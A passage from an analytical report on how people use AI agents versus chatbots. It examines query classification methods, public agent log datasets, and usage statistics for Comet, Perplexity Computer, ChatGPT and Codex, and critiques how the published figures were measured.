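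"Use" in that study also means downloads, which Stein could obtain for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools. A developer may download a tool once and run it many times, or never run it. The figures are good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but they don't measure the share of tool calls that changed something. To measure that, a researcher would have to inspect each call's inputs and look for results such as an order number on a confirmation page or a new event in a calendar.

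### Sorting queries by purpose

Researchers can't tell what a person wanted just from knowing that a query was agentic, so most studies also label each query's purpose. Yang and colleagues built their categories from the queries. They drew a random sample and turned each query into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For example, "Unsubscribe me from these shops" and "get me off their mailing lists" share few words but should have similar embeddings.

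They then grouped the embeddings with K-means clustering, a standard method that divides points into K groups. If x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings and μ₁ to μ_K are the centres of the groups, the method looks for the centres that minimise

Σᵢ minₖ ‖xᵢ − μₖ‖²

which is the sum of the squared distances from each query to its nearest centre. The program starts with K provisional centres and assigns each query to the closest one. It moves each centre to the average of its queries, reassigns the queries, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

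The clustering produced numbered groups without names. To describe each group, the researchers joined sample queries from it into one text and summarised that text. They then merged, split, trimmed and expanded the groups by hand. When too many queries ended up under "Other", they clustered those again to find missing categories. The finished list has six topics, 25 subtopics and 90 tasks, and a separate classifier used it to label the agentic queries of 100,000 users.

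The manual work matters because similarity of meaning is a poor guide to the action a query requests. "Compare prices for this kettle" and "buy this kettle" are likely to sit close together because both are about buying a kettle. In the finished list, they share a topic and subtopic but have different tasks. Each query gets one topic and one subtopic but can have several tasks, so the request to unsubscribe from frequent promotional emails counts both as searching emails and as deleting or unsubscribing. Task shares can therefore add up to more than 100%, and a researcher can't find the share of read-only queries by adding up the reading tasks.

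Johnston and colleagues wrote a fixed two-level list of categories for Codex and had a model assign each request to one main category. They instructed the model to label requests by the outcome the user asked for and ignore the tools the agent used. A request to analyse sales figures is therefore data analysis, even if the agent wrote a program to do it. Labels based on tool calls would class that request as coding, and would make nearly all users look like programmers, because agents now write code for all sorts of jobs.

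### Checking the labels

Yang and colleagues tested their purpose labels on 1,000 agentic queries. Two or three people labelled each query independently, and they disagreed about the main topic and subtopic of 370 queries. The researchers attributed most of the disagreement to uneven quality among the annotators. They reviewed those 370 queries themselves and used their decisions as the reference labels, along with the agreed labels for the other 630.

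The classifier matched the reference in 89% of cases for topic, 83% for subtopic, 81% for task and 83% for context (personal, professional or educational use). The task figure covers only queries where the topic and subtopic were already right, so the classifier got all three right in about 68% of cases (0.832 × 0.813).

That leaves nearly a third of the task labels in doubt, though the reference labels are uncertain too. If annotators disagreed on 37% of queries, some of those queries probably had no single right label. For example, "Find a course on spreadsheets that my company will pay for" could be learning, shopping or career development. When a classifier disagrees with the reference on such a query, its choice is still defensible.

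Labelling errors matter more for some results than for others. With 1,000 queries, the margin of sampling error on the subtopic figure is about 2.3 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for the whole set. But calendar management made up only 0.9% of agentic queries, so about nine of the 1,000 would have been about calendars, far too few to measure how well the classifier recognises them. Mislabelled queries from large categories can also inflate small categories the most.

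The researchers drew all 1,000 queries from those that had already triggered the agent and that an earlier filter had classed as free of harmful content. The check therefore can't reveal errors by the trigger classifier or show how well the purpose labels work on harmful requests.

A classifier can also be consistent without being right. When Yang and colleagues ran theirs three times on the same queries, the runs agreed with each other on 97% of topics, but with the reference on only 89%. Ning and colleagues found 95% agreement between two models' labels for 2,000 pairs of search queries, but models that learned from similar text may make similar mistakes. Comparing labels with an outside fact is more convincing. Johnston and colleagues did this for a classifier that guesses whether a Codex user is a developer, checking its guesses for a small group of OpenAI employees against their job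 titles. It classed over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. However, OpenAI's staff are unusually heavy users, and it may be harder to guess the job of someone who sends three requests a month.

### Logs that outsiders can study

Researchers outside the AI companies can't repeat most of this work, because the companies publish totals but not the logs. The public datasets cover narrower kinds of use.

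AgentLogs is the largest of them for agents that carry out work. It contains 75.6 million log entries from 40,565 popular public code repositories on GitHub. For each agent run, it includes the request, the model's reasoning, every tool call with its inputs and results, and the tokens used. GitHub already showed all this on the repositories' pages, so Richards and colleagues could collect it without asking developers to sign up. They also kept runs that failed. The average run with a log made 45.6 tool calls, of which about 40% viewed, searched or edited files and 37% ran commands.

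The four rules would be hard to apply to this data. All of it is agentic if classified by product. Comet's rule would exclude most of the tool calls, because the agent works on a copy of the code in a temporary workspace, and only 3.8% of calls were operations on GitHub itself, such as reading an issue or posting a comment. Yet the usual result is a pull request, a proposed change to a real project that other people may accept. Some runs also lack a human message, since a failed automatic test triggered 1.9% of runs and a security, quality or coverage alert triggered another 0.3%. The dataset provides limited evidence about agents in general, because 98.8% of the runs with a recorded workflow came from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and private projects are missing.

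SWE-chat covers nearly 18,000 conversations between developers and coding agents, with more than 229,000 user messages, in 707 repositories. Unlike AgentLogs, it includes agents that run on developers' own computers. But developers had to install a logging tool and save its records alongside their code. Richards and colleagues point out that this favours successful work, because people seldom save the record of an attempt they abandoned. TraceLab has 4,265 conversations from 43 developers but leaves out the prompts, the tool inputs and the agents' output, so it can show how long agents ran and which tools they used, but not what the developers asked for.

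Researchers studying ordinary chatbot use can ask people to donate their chat histories. Amani and colleagues obtained 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including the searches used to produce each answer. Such histories are too personal to publish, so the researchers released their code with made-up data in the same format. Another team could check the method but would have to find its own donors to check the results.

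Ning and colleagues published their search logs after removing addresses and other identifying details. These logs are the best public record of agents that only read. The service searches fixed copies of the web, so no request can change a site. Every session would count as agentic under the any-tool rule, none would under Comet's rule, and many of the longer ones would under Dubois and colleagues' criterion of a self-directed loop.

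More than 90% of the sessions with several searches had ten searches or fewer, and 89% of the gaps between searches were under a minute. A model labelled about 89% of a sample of these sessions as fact-finding, 7% as reasoning through a complex question and 4% as looking up how to do something. Agents looking for facts were the most likely to repeat nearly the same query, and they did so more as the session went on, a pattern much like the loops that Yao and colleagues saw in ReAct.

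To test whether agents build on what they find, Ning and colleagues measured what share of the new words in each query had appeared in documents the agent had already retrieved. The average was 54%. Some of these matches must be coincidence, because a model can produce a word without taking it from the documents. Still, the log shows that in many sessions later queries build on earlier results, even though the searches don't change the web itself.

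The requests came from only 558 network addresses over about six months, or some 26,000 per address. Much of the traffic therefore probably came from programs running large batches of searches, and the mix of purposes may not resemble what people ask an agent in a browser. No public dataset described here covers that kind of browser use. Relabelling Comet's shopping, booking and email queries under a different rule still requires Perplexity's logs.

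## What people ask for

Researchers distinguished requests for information from requests for action long before AI agents existed. In *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), Andrei Broder divided search queries into informational queries, navigational queries (to reach a particular website), and transactional queries (to do something online, such as shop or download a file). Search engines replied to all of them with links, and people did the shopping and downloading themselves. Agents can now do some of this for them, but people also have agents look up a great deal of information, so the division between chatbot and agent requests only partly matches the one between informational and transactional queries.

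### Asking, doing and expressing

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A model then sorted the messages by what the user seemed to want. In "asking" messages, the user wants information or advice. In "doing" messages, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. In "expressing" messages, such as greetings, the user wants neither. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing.

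The "doing" category is misleading for anyone interested in agents because it mixes chatbot queries with agentic ones. The classifier's instructions give examples such as making an email more formal, drafting a report, and extracting names and dates from a text, which all produce text inside the conversation. A request to write to a landlord about a broken boiler counts as doing, even though the user still has to send the letter. An instruction to unsubscribe someone from newsletters would also count, though it requires action outside the conversation.

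The "doing" category must have included very few agentic queries. Chatterji and colleagues describe exchanging text messages as the most typical way of using ChatGPT. Among work-related messages, 56% were "doing" messages, and nearly 35% were "doing" messages about writing. About two-thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, for example by editing or translating it.

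The share of doing messages also fell. In July 2024, asking and doing each made up about 46% of messages. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and expressing to 13.8%, while doing had dropped to 34.6%. But the number of doing messages more than quadrupled, from roughly 210 million a day to 910 million, because total messages grew from 451 million a day to 2.6 billion.

Practical guidance, meaning advice fitted to the person, made up about 29% of messages. Seeking information and writing each made up about 24% by the end of the period. A request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times counts as seeking information, while a request for a training plan counts as practical guidance. Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of all messages, and computer programming only 4.2%.

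*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026, covering the Gemini app, the AI Mode search service and unpaid use of the Gemini API. More than 86% of the conversations in the app and AI Mode were unrelated to paid work. People asked about running a household, possible purchases and appliance repairs. Government services and civic obligations came up almost twenty times as often as the time people spend on them would predict.

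Dealing with a government office often means filling in a form. A chatbot can explain the form, but the person still has to complete it, whereas an agent could do that on the office's website. The ATLAS figures suggest plenty of demand for help with such chores, though they can't show how many people would let an agent do them.

Non-routine cognitive tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or designing something, accounted for almost 65% of the work-related interactions that Iscenko and colleagues studied. For these tasks, people mostly wanted a partial draft, a review of existing work, ideas or information. They tried to have the AI complete a task from start to finish in fewer than 10% of these conversations. An earlier Anthropic study, which Iscenko and colleagues cite, classed 43% of Claude use as automation, but the two studies used different methods and definitions.

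Neither figure measures whether the AI acts in the outside world. If someone asks for a complete market report and pastes it into an email, the AI has automated the writing but hasn't accessed the email account. ATLAS also leaves out Google's agentic coding tools and its Workspace office software, where more of the agentic queries might be. It is best read as describing chat use in 2026, which looks much like ChatGPT use in 2025 and mostly involves advice, information and help with text.

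### What Comet users handed over

The fullest breakdown of requests to a browser agent is still Yang and colleagues' classification of all the agentic queries that 100,000 Comet users sent from July to October 2025. They counted only queries that used browser control, a connector or an API.

| Topic | Share of agentic queries | Largest subtopic, as a share of all agentic queries |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and workflow | 36.2% | Editing documents and forms, 7.8% |
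| Learning and research | 20.8% | Courses, 12.9% |
| Media and entertainment | 15.8% | Social media and messaging, 6.7% |
| Shopping and commerce | 10.0% | Goods, 8.9% |
| Job and career | 7.1% | Professional networking, 3.6% |
| Travel and leisure | 6.7% | Flights and transport, 2.7% |
| Other | 3.4% | |

Some of these shares are close to ChatGPT's. Courses made up 12.9% of Comet's agentic queries, and tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT's messages. Programming made up 3.7% on Comet and 4.2% on ChatGPT. The two studies defined their categories differently, so small differences aren't meaningful, but students and programmers evidently use both kinds of product. The products differ more in where the work happens. Instead of pasting an exercise into the conversation, as a ChatGPT user does, a Comet user can have the agent open the course page.

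About 55% of the queries were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Shopping for goods was the largest personal subtopic, at 15.6% of personal queries, and courses made up 84% of the educational ones. Nearly a quarter of the professional queries were for networking (12.5%) or looking for jobs (11.0%), which people often do for themselves rather than for an employer.

A few websites accounted for much of the traffic. Google's document editors had 12.0% of agentic queries, email services 11.2%, LinkedIn 9.4%, YouTube 7.0% and Amazon 3.5%, together 43%. LinkedIn's share of professional queries was 29.6%. The top five sites for music received 97% of music queries, but the top five for managing accounts received only 28% of those queries, since people have accounts on many sites. These percentages are not fully exact. The study's tables list Amazon at 3.46% of all agentic queries but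 at 3.84% for shopping for goods alone, which should be no larger than the total.

People's requests also changed as they got used to the agent. Travel and media made up a larger share of users' first agentic queries than of all their queries, while productivity, learning and career made up a smaller share. Perhaps people tried the agent on a holiday search or a video before trusting it with coursework or a document. The start of the university term could also explain some of the shift, because Perplexity was promoting Comet to students at the time.

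### How much of it was reading

Topics don't show whether the agent changed anything. A productivity query may edit a spreadsheet or only summarise one. The tasks in the study's finest level of classification are more informative, and these were the ten commonest:

| Task | Share of agentic queries | Searching or summarising? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with course exercises | 9.41% | No |
| Summarise or analyse research information | 6.71% | Yes |
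| Create or edit documents and forms | 6.58% | No |
| Search or filter products | 6.43% | Yes |
| Search or filter research information | 5.95% | Yes |
| Summarise or analyse product information | 5.18% | Yes |
| Manage settings and profiles | 4.33% | No |
| Summarise or analyse course materials | 3.69% | Yes |
| Navigate courses | 3.31% | No |
| Search or filter social media posts and messages | 3.29% | Yes |

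Six of the ten tasks involve searching or summarising, and they account for about 31 of the ten tasks' 55 percentage points. The most common task, helping with an exercise, is ambiguous because it could mean explaining a question or filling in the answers to a quiz.

The top ten tasks are typical of those in the study's detailed tables, which list every task that appears in more than 5% of its subtopic's queries. The percentages in those tables add up to about 137 points, of which 76 are for searching or summarising. That is 56%, almost the same proportion as in the top ten.

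These are proportions of labels, and one query can have several labels. Yang and colleagues describe the top ten tasks as 55% of queries, but that sum counts many queries twice. Research made up 7.9% of agentic queries, yet its two tasks add 12.7 points to the sum, because most people who wanted the agent to find research also wanted a summary. Each query has only one subtopic, so the ten tasks can't cover more than about 44% of queries. The six searching and summarising tasks cover between 20% and 24%.

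Many queries also combine reading with acting, such as the request to unsubscribe from promotional emails. By a rough estimate from the tables, at least 43% of all agentic queries involved more than reading. This estimate counts only the most common task in each subtopic other than searching or summarising. The minimum falls to 34% if courses are left out, where the labels are hardest to interpret.

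People used agents both to take actions and to find information, and much of the reading happened in places an ordinary web search can't reach. Searching was the most common email task, at 49% of email queries, and the agent could do it because it was working in a browser where the user had a mailbox open. Many people may have wanted an assistant that could see their own pages, whether or not it changed anything on them.

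Few agentic queries included a consequential final step. Sending an email appeared in 0.55% of them, booking a flight or other transport in 0.26%, buying or selling stocks in 0.18%, and booking a hotel or other lodging in 0.10%. Of the queries about shopping for goods, 72% included searching for products and 20% included adding something to a basket. Making a purchase isn't among the tasks listed for goods, so it must have appeared in no more than 5% of those queries.

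Other actions were common. Two-thirds of queries about job searches involved completing applications, 77% of those about online games had the agent play, and 85% of those about documents had it create or edit one. The stakes could explain this pattern, since a wrong flight can cost hundreds of dollars while a bad edit or a lost game of chess does little harm. The agent may also have often got stuck at the checkout, or users may have let it fill the basket and then paid themselves. The log records what the agent did in one query, not what the person did next.

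### Finished work in Computer and Codex

People use Perplexity's later agent, Computer, for a different mix of tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* reports the purposes of 100,000 randomly sampled queries from the agent's first three months in 2026. Research and analysis was the largest category, at 25.8%, followed by creating documents and other assets, at 18.6%. About a third of the outputs people expected were structured products such as documents, websites, spreadsheets or collections of code. About 5% of queries only explored what Computer could do, and that share was shrinking.

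The subjects were mostly office work. Software and IT led with 13.8%, followed by finance and investing at 10.8%, marketing and sales at 7.6%, and general business operations at 7.0%. Healthcare, education and law each accounted for between 5% and 7%. Comet users had asked for far more help with entertainment and shopping, which suit a browser agent better than one that builds slide decks. Product design and price affect what people ask for, so a difference between Comet in 2025 and Computer in 2026 doesn't show that people in general moved from shopping to finance.

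OpenAI's Codex began as a tool for programmers, and Johnston and colleagues found that the most common categories of task for every group of users were still engineering operations, writing code, understanding existing code, managing applications and checking code changes. Outside software, people had Codex draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication. In firms where the researchers knew people's job titles, staff in sales, marketing and recruiting often used it to produce documents and similar written work, which the study calls knowledge artefacts. OpenAI's own employees used it more than others did for research and business processes.

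Johnston and colleagues argue that people use agents for production rather than consultation, in contrast to ChatGPT, where nearly half of messages were "asking". The contrast is probably real, since debugging a program or configuring an application is hardly a conversation, but the two categories overlap. Someone who wants to understand existing code is asking a question, even if the agent has to open twenty files to answer it. ChatGPT's "doing" messages were also production, since they gave people drafts or tables. The larger change is that the system does more of the job. An agent edits files in the user's own project instead of giving the user a paragraph to paste somewhere.

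### The same people on two products

Comparing Codex with ChatGPT, or Comet with Gemini, mixes up the product with the people who choose it. A programmer who uses Codex would probably send unusual questions to a chatbot too. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* gets around this by comparing requests from the same people. The researchers took 5,000 users of both Search and Computer and drew one opening query at random from each person's use of each product. This gave 5,000 pairs of queries, usually about different things. (The study's other comparison, of nearly identical requests sent to both products, answers a different question.)

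A model rated each query by the highest level of thinking it required on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research. The six levels are remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create, and the last three count as higher-order thinking. For example, "When did the law change?" would be rated as remember, and "build me a dashboard of our sales" would be rated as create.

| | Search | Computer |
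|---|---|---|
| Create | 26% | 50% |
| Analyse or evaluate | 29% | 26% |
| All higher-order thinking | 55% | 76% |
| Remember | 21% | 7% |
| Non-routine work needing judgement or creativity | 53% | 71% |
| Needs expertise in three or more fields | 17% | 51% |

Higher-order thinking was more common on Computer than on Search (76% against 55%), entirely because people more often asked Computer to create something. Analysis and evaluation were slightly less common on Computer, so its queries were not more demanding across the board.

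The study also matched each query to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what different jobs involve. O\*NET groups work into 37 activities at its broadest level. One of these, getting information, appeared in 58% of Computer queries and 56% of Search queries. Recording or documenting information was 30 percentage points more common on Computer, thinking creatively 24 points and analysing data 14 points. This fits what Comet's tasks showed, which is that requests to an agent still involve looking things up, but more of them also ask for other work.

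### Does the filter produce the result?

The researchers kept a Computer query only if its session used at least one execution tool, such as one that writes a file or runs code. They did not apply this filter to Search queries. "Create" on Bloom's scale covers producing code, reports and designs, so the filter favours "create" requests, which were common among the Computer queries in the comparison.

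The size of this effect depends on how many Computer queries the filter removed and what they asked for. Suppose it removed 40% of them, and that 26% of those asked for something to be created, as in Search. The creation rate for all Computer queries would then be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 26%, or about 40%, and the gap with Search would shrink from 24 points to 14. Under that assumption, a substantial gap remains if the filter keeps a large share of queries, but the published 24 points applies only to sessions in which the agent carried something out, not to everything people typed into Computer.

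Labelling errors matter less here than for small categories. If the model wrongly classified one query in ten, in both directions and on both products, the true creation rates would be 20% for Search and 50% for Computer. Random errors like these make a difference look smaller. Labelling errors could create a difference only if the model erred differently on the two products, for instance by reading an elaborate prompt as more creative than a short one with the same aim. That could have happened with the counts of activities and fields of expertise, because a longer request gives a model more to label.

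Even perfect labels would not show why the requests differ. Someone with access to both products has good reason to send quick questions to Search and large jobs to Computer, which takes longer and costs more. The comparison shows how people divide their requests between the two, but to show that Computer led them to attempt more ambitious work, a study would need data on how they handled such jobs before they had it. Some may have made their dashboards in a spreadsheet or paid someone else to make them.

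### New kinds of work

According to the study, 23% of Computer queries involved at least one work task that never appeared in the same users' Search queries. The tasks come from O\*NET's most detailed level, a list of 18,796 statements such as "Develop application-specific software". The figure falls to 5% with a broader list of 2,087 activities, and to under 1% with a list of 332.

"Never appeared" refers to the pooled sample of 5,000 Search queries, one per person. A user whose Computer query involved a supposedly new task may have sent the same task to Search the day before. The Search queries also received only about 11,900 task labels (5,000 × 2.38), so thousands of the 18,796 statements had to be missing regardless of what people asked for. A task that turns up once in every 5,000 queries on both products has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000 Search queries,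 or (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰. Computer queries averaged more labels each, 3.81, which gave them more chances to include a rare task.

Chance can't easily explain which tasks were new, though. They clustered in software and web development, writing manuals and other documentation, and making charts and graphics, whereas random gaps in the Search sample would have been scattered across all sorts of jobs. People probably do take some kinds of production work to Computer that they seldom take to Search, but the 23% partly reflects the long list of tasks and the small sample. Comparing two separate samples of Search queries, and counting the tasks in one that were missing from the other, would give a fairer baseline.

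The study found a similar result for occupations. The researchers assigned each of 8,000 people to one of eight occupational groups, such as healthcare or financial services, based on the subjects they searched for most. On average, 59% of people's Computer queries fell outside their own group, compared with 50% of their Search queries. The gap was widest for people in management, at 19 percentage points, and was only 1 point in financial services. The researchers conclude that agents help people work across occupational boundaries.

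Part of this gap follows from the method. Someone equally interested in health and finance might happen to make six searches about health and four about finance. The method would assign this person to healthcare, so 40% of their searches would be outside the group. If their Computer queries then split evenly between the two subjects, 50% would be outside, a gap of 10 points even though their interests never changed. Using one set of searches to assign the occupation and another to measure how often people leave it would remove this effect. A model also labelled Computer queries directly, while Search queries were assigned by topic, which could widen or narrow the gap. For these reasons the occupational result is weaker evidence than the difference in creation.

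### Larger tasks in Codex

People have also been giving Codex bigger tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model read requests and estimate how long each would take an experienced person without AI. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual users sent at least one request worth an hour or more of human work, and 2.1% sent at least one worth eight hours. By May 2026, those shares rose to 70.2% and 25.6%.

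This doesn't mean that a quarter of requests were a day's work. A user who sends two hundred small requests and a single large one counts the same as a user who sends nothing but large ones. The shares can also rise just because people send more requests. If each request has a fixed probability p of being large and a user sends n of them in a month, the chance of at least one large request is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

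If the chance p that a given request is large had stayed the same, going from 35.4% to 70.2% would take about 2.8 times as many requests per user, which is plausible for a product that was improving quickly. Going from 2.1% to 25.6% would take about 14 times as many, or more if most of the large requests came from a minority of users. Heavier use alone therefore probably doesn't explain the growth in day-long tasks, and people probably became more willing to ask for them.

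The largest requests usually come early. In May 2026, the first turn of a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over the main job at the start and then ask for corrections and additions. Counting turns gives these small adjustments the same weight as the original job, so it understates how much of the work people delegate in a single request.

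The sample is limited to 0.1% of individual accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train on their data, and leaves out companies. Codex's weekly users also grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so most of the people counted in May were not counted in December. New users might have made larger requests than established users, or they might have started with smaller ones, hiding some of the growth in established users' requests.

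The estimated time also doesn't measure completed work, because the model bases its estimate on the text of the request. "Build an online shop with user accounts and payments" could easily receive an estimate of several days, whether Codex delivers a working shop or a broken page. The figures are good evidence that people's ambitions for the agent grew, but what they get back may have improved much less.

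## Who uses agents, and how heavily

The people who gave Codex day-long jobs were a small minority of OpenAI's customers. Johnston and colleagues studied people with personal accounts who had been active on ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days before June 11, 2026. Fewer than 1% of them had used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens.

### A few per cent of users

Far more people use chatbots than agents. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of US adults used chatbots, and about half of those did so every day (*About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*). *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work. Among all adults, 44% used ChatGPT, with higher use among those under 50 (57%) than among older people (28%). The overall figure was 34% a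 year earlier, though Pew has since reworded the question.

Agent use grew quickly in the second half of 2026. At the start of June, Codex had just over 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI announced that Codex and the new ChatGPT Work together had 10 million users, nearly double the number earlier that month, according to 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. By late September, the two products had more than 35 million weekly users, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That was about 2.9% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, a total given in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

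Part of this growth may come from relabeling, because Johnston and colleagues' chat figures included the ChatGPT agent that Work later replaced. Someone who used the old agent in June and Work in September would be counted first as a chat user and then as an agent user, even if they did the same things with both. ChatGPT users can also switch to Work with a toggle, so some of the 35 million may have tried it only once that week. But the figure leaves out people who used a connector in an ordinary chat.

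OpenAI's user total can't show whether people are moving from chat to agents. CTV News reported that the billion active users OpenAI announced in August covered ChatGPT, Codex and Work together, and someone who switched between them would not change that total.

### Counting people and counting text

The gap between users and tokens appears in all three groups that Johnston and colleagues studied and is widest for personal accounts.

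| Group, June 2026 | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Among individuals, at most 1% of users generated 16.5% of the tokens in Codex, while nearly everyone else generated the other 83.5% in ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore generated at least about 20 times as many tokens there as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. In organisations the ratio was between 8 and 10, depending on how many Codex users also used ChatGPT.

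Generating 20 times as many tokens doesn't mean Codex users got 20 times as much done. An agent has to write out its tool calls, and a coding agent may write a program, test it and rewrite it several times before the user sees a result. A chatbot that answers a medical question in 200 tokens may have helped more than an agent that used 50,000 on a failed repair. Counting tokens also gives a lot of weight to programming, where the output is long, and very little to an agent that sends a one-line email.

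Counting queries avoids this problem but gives a quick "thanks" the same weight as a day-long job. User counts best show how many people have changed their habits, and token counts show where models generate most of their output.

### The average engineer and all engineers together

A "share of tokens" can mean the average of each person's share or the share of everyone's tokens combined. In organisations where Johnston and colleagues had good data on job titles, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the tokens those engineers generated.

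Suppose a firm has four engineers. Three use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each. The fourth uses only Codex and generates 22,000. Their individual Codex shares are 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which average 25%. But Codex accounts for 22,000 of their 25,000 combined tokens, or 88%.

If engineer i generates cᵢ tokens in Codex and tᵢ in total, and there are n engineers, the two measures are:

average share = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ / tᵢ)

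pooled share = Σᵢ cᵢ / Σᵢ tᵢ

The average gives every engineer the same weight. The pooled share weights each engineer by their total output, so one very heavy user can count for more than a whole office of lighter users. Neither number is typical of the engineers in the example, since three of the four never use Codex.

The same gap appears in other jobs. Among legal staff in these organisations, the average share was 1.9% and the pooled share 17.6%. Agents accounted for about a sixth of the group's tokens, but nearly all the staff used them for a smaller share of their own AI work. For OpenAI's workforce, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) puts the average share at just over 85%, compared with the pooled 99.8%.

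Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations, but only 12-fold inside OpenAI, where many non-developers already used it. Large multiples are easy to reach from a base near zero, and OpenAI also released desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts during this period. Developers were still the largest group of users in June.

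### Comet's early and late users

Perplexity released Comet in stages, which let Yang and colleagues compare people who got access at different times. They used two ratios. The adoption ratio is a group's share of agent adopters (people who made at least one agentic query) divided by its share of all Comet users. The usage ratio is the group's share of agentic queries divided by its share of users. A ratio of 1 means the group adopts or uses the agent in proportion to its size.

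| Access from | Share of users | Share of adopters | Share of agentic queries | Adoption ratio | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9, 2025 | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% | 1.79 | 4.40 |
| August 13, 2025 | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| October 2, 2025 | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The first group's usage ratio is 18.9 / 4.3 = 4.40, so its members made 4.4 times as many agentic queries as the average Comet user. The last group's ratio is 32.7 / 67.4 = 0.49, or about half the average. The main result is that the earliest users made nine times as many agentic queries per person as the latest (4.40 / 0.49).

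The factor of nine arises because the first group was 2.2 times as likely to try the agent (adoption ratios of 1.79 and 0.80) and those who tried it made about four times as many queries each.

However, the first and last groups had different amounts of time to use Comet. The data ends on October 22, so the first group had up to 106 days and the last had at most 21. Dividing each group's usage ratio by the days available gives about 0.042 for the first group, 0.024 for the second and 0.023 for the third. This reduces the first group's lead over the third from nine times to 1.8 and leaves the other two groups almost level. The correction is rough because people didn't all start on the first possible day, but most of the ninefold gap could reflect how long people had been able to use the agent.

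The remaining gap may reflect users' money and enthusiasm more than their early access. The July group was made up of subscribers to Perplexity's $200-a-month Max plan and selected people from a waiting list. Pro subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got Comet in August, and it opened to everyone in October. People who pay $200 a month for an AI product would probably use its agent heavily whenever they got it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the release plan determined who the early users were. Perplexity would have had to choose those users at random to separate the effect of early access from the kind of person who had it.

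Overall use was rising fast when the data ended. Half of all agentic queries came in the 21 days after the general release, when the daily average was about four times that of the previous 12 weeks.

### Occupation and country

Yang and colleagues also inferred the occupations of 100,000 Comet users from samples of their recent queries. Dividing a group's usage ratio by its adoption ratio shows how many agentic queries its average adopter made, relative to the average adopter overall.

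| Inferred occupation | Adoption ratio | Usage ratio | Queries per adopter (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.18 |
| Management and entrepreneurship | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Students | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Digital technology | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Hospitality, events and tourism | 1.36 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| Financial services | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Healthcare and human services | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
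| Public service and safety | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

People in digital technology made 29.6% of the agentic queries, more than any other group, mainly because so many Comet users work in that field. Individually, they used the agent only a little more than average. People in marketing used it more, making nearly three times as many agentic queries per user as people in public service. Students were no more likely than others to try the agent, but those who did used it more heavily than any other group in the table, which fits the large share of queries about courses.

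Oddly, people classified as hospitality workers were the most likely to try the agent, but those who adopted it used it lightly. One possible reason is that the classifier assigned occupations based on what people typed rather than their job titles. Someone planning a holiday asks about hotels and flights, much as a travel agent does, and travel was especially common among people's first agentic queries. Some people in this group may have been planning their own holidays. Student status is more reliable because an outside company verified it.

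Richer countries tended to have more agent users per person. Across the 100 countries with the most adopters, the correlation between adopters per million people and GDP per person was 0.85, with both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between agentic queries per million people and GDP per person was almost the same, at 0.86. Average years of schooling had a correlation of 0.75 with both adopters and queries per million people.

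These correlations use adopters per million people, whereas the adoption ratio compares adopters with Comet users. Adopters per million equals Comet users per million multiplied by the share of those users who try the agent. Even if Comet users in rich and poor countries were equally likely to try the agent, the correlation could still be strong because more people in rich countries had Comet.

The staged release of Comet may partly explain the correlation between a country's wealth and its use of agents. For almost three of the study's three and a half months, most people could get Comet only with a paid subscription, and $20 a month is a much larger share of income in Nigeria than in Norway. Pro subscribers in the United States also got access before those elsewhere. The correlation is good evidence that early use was concentrated in rich countries, but it doesn't show that people in poorer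 countries were less interested in agents.

### Do agents replace chat?

Codex replaced ChatGPT as the main AI tool inside OpenAI within a year. Through August 2025, the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens in Codex. By December, engineers had moved most of their use there. The legal and recruiting departments still barely used it in January 2026, but their Codex share reached about 20% in early April and 75% within another month. By June, 98% of employees used Codex, according to *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026).

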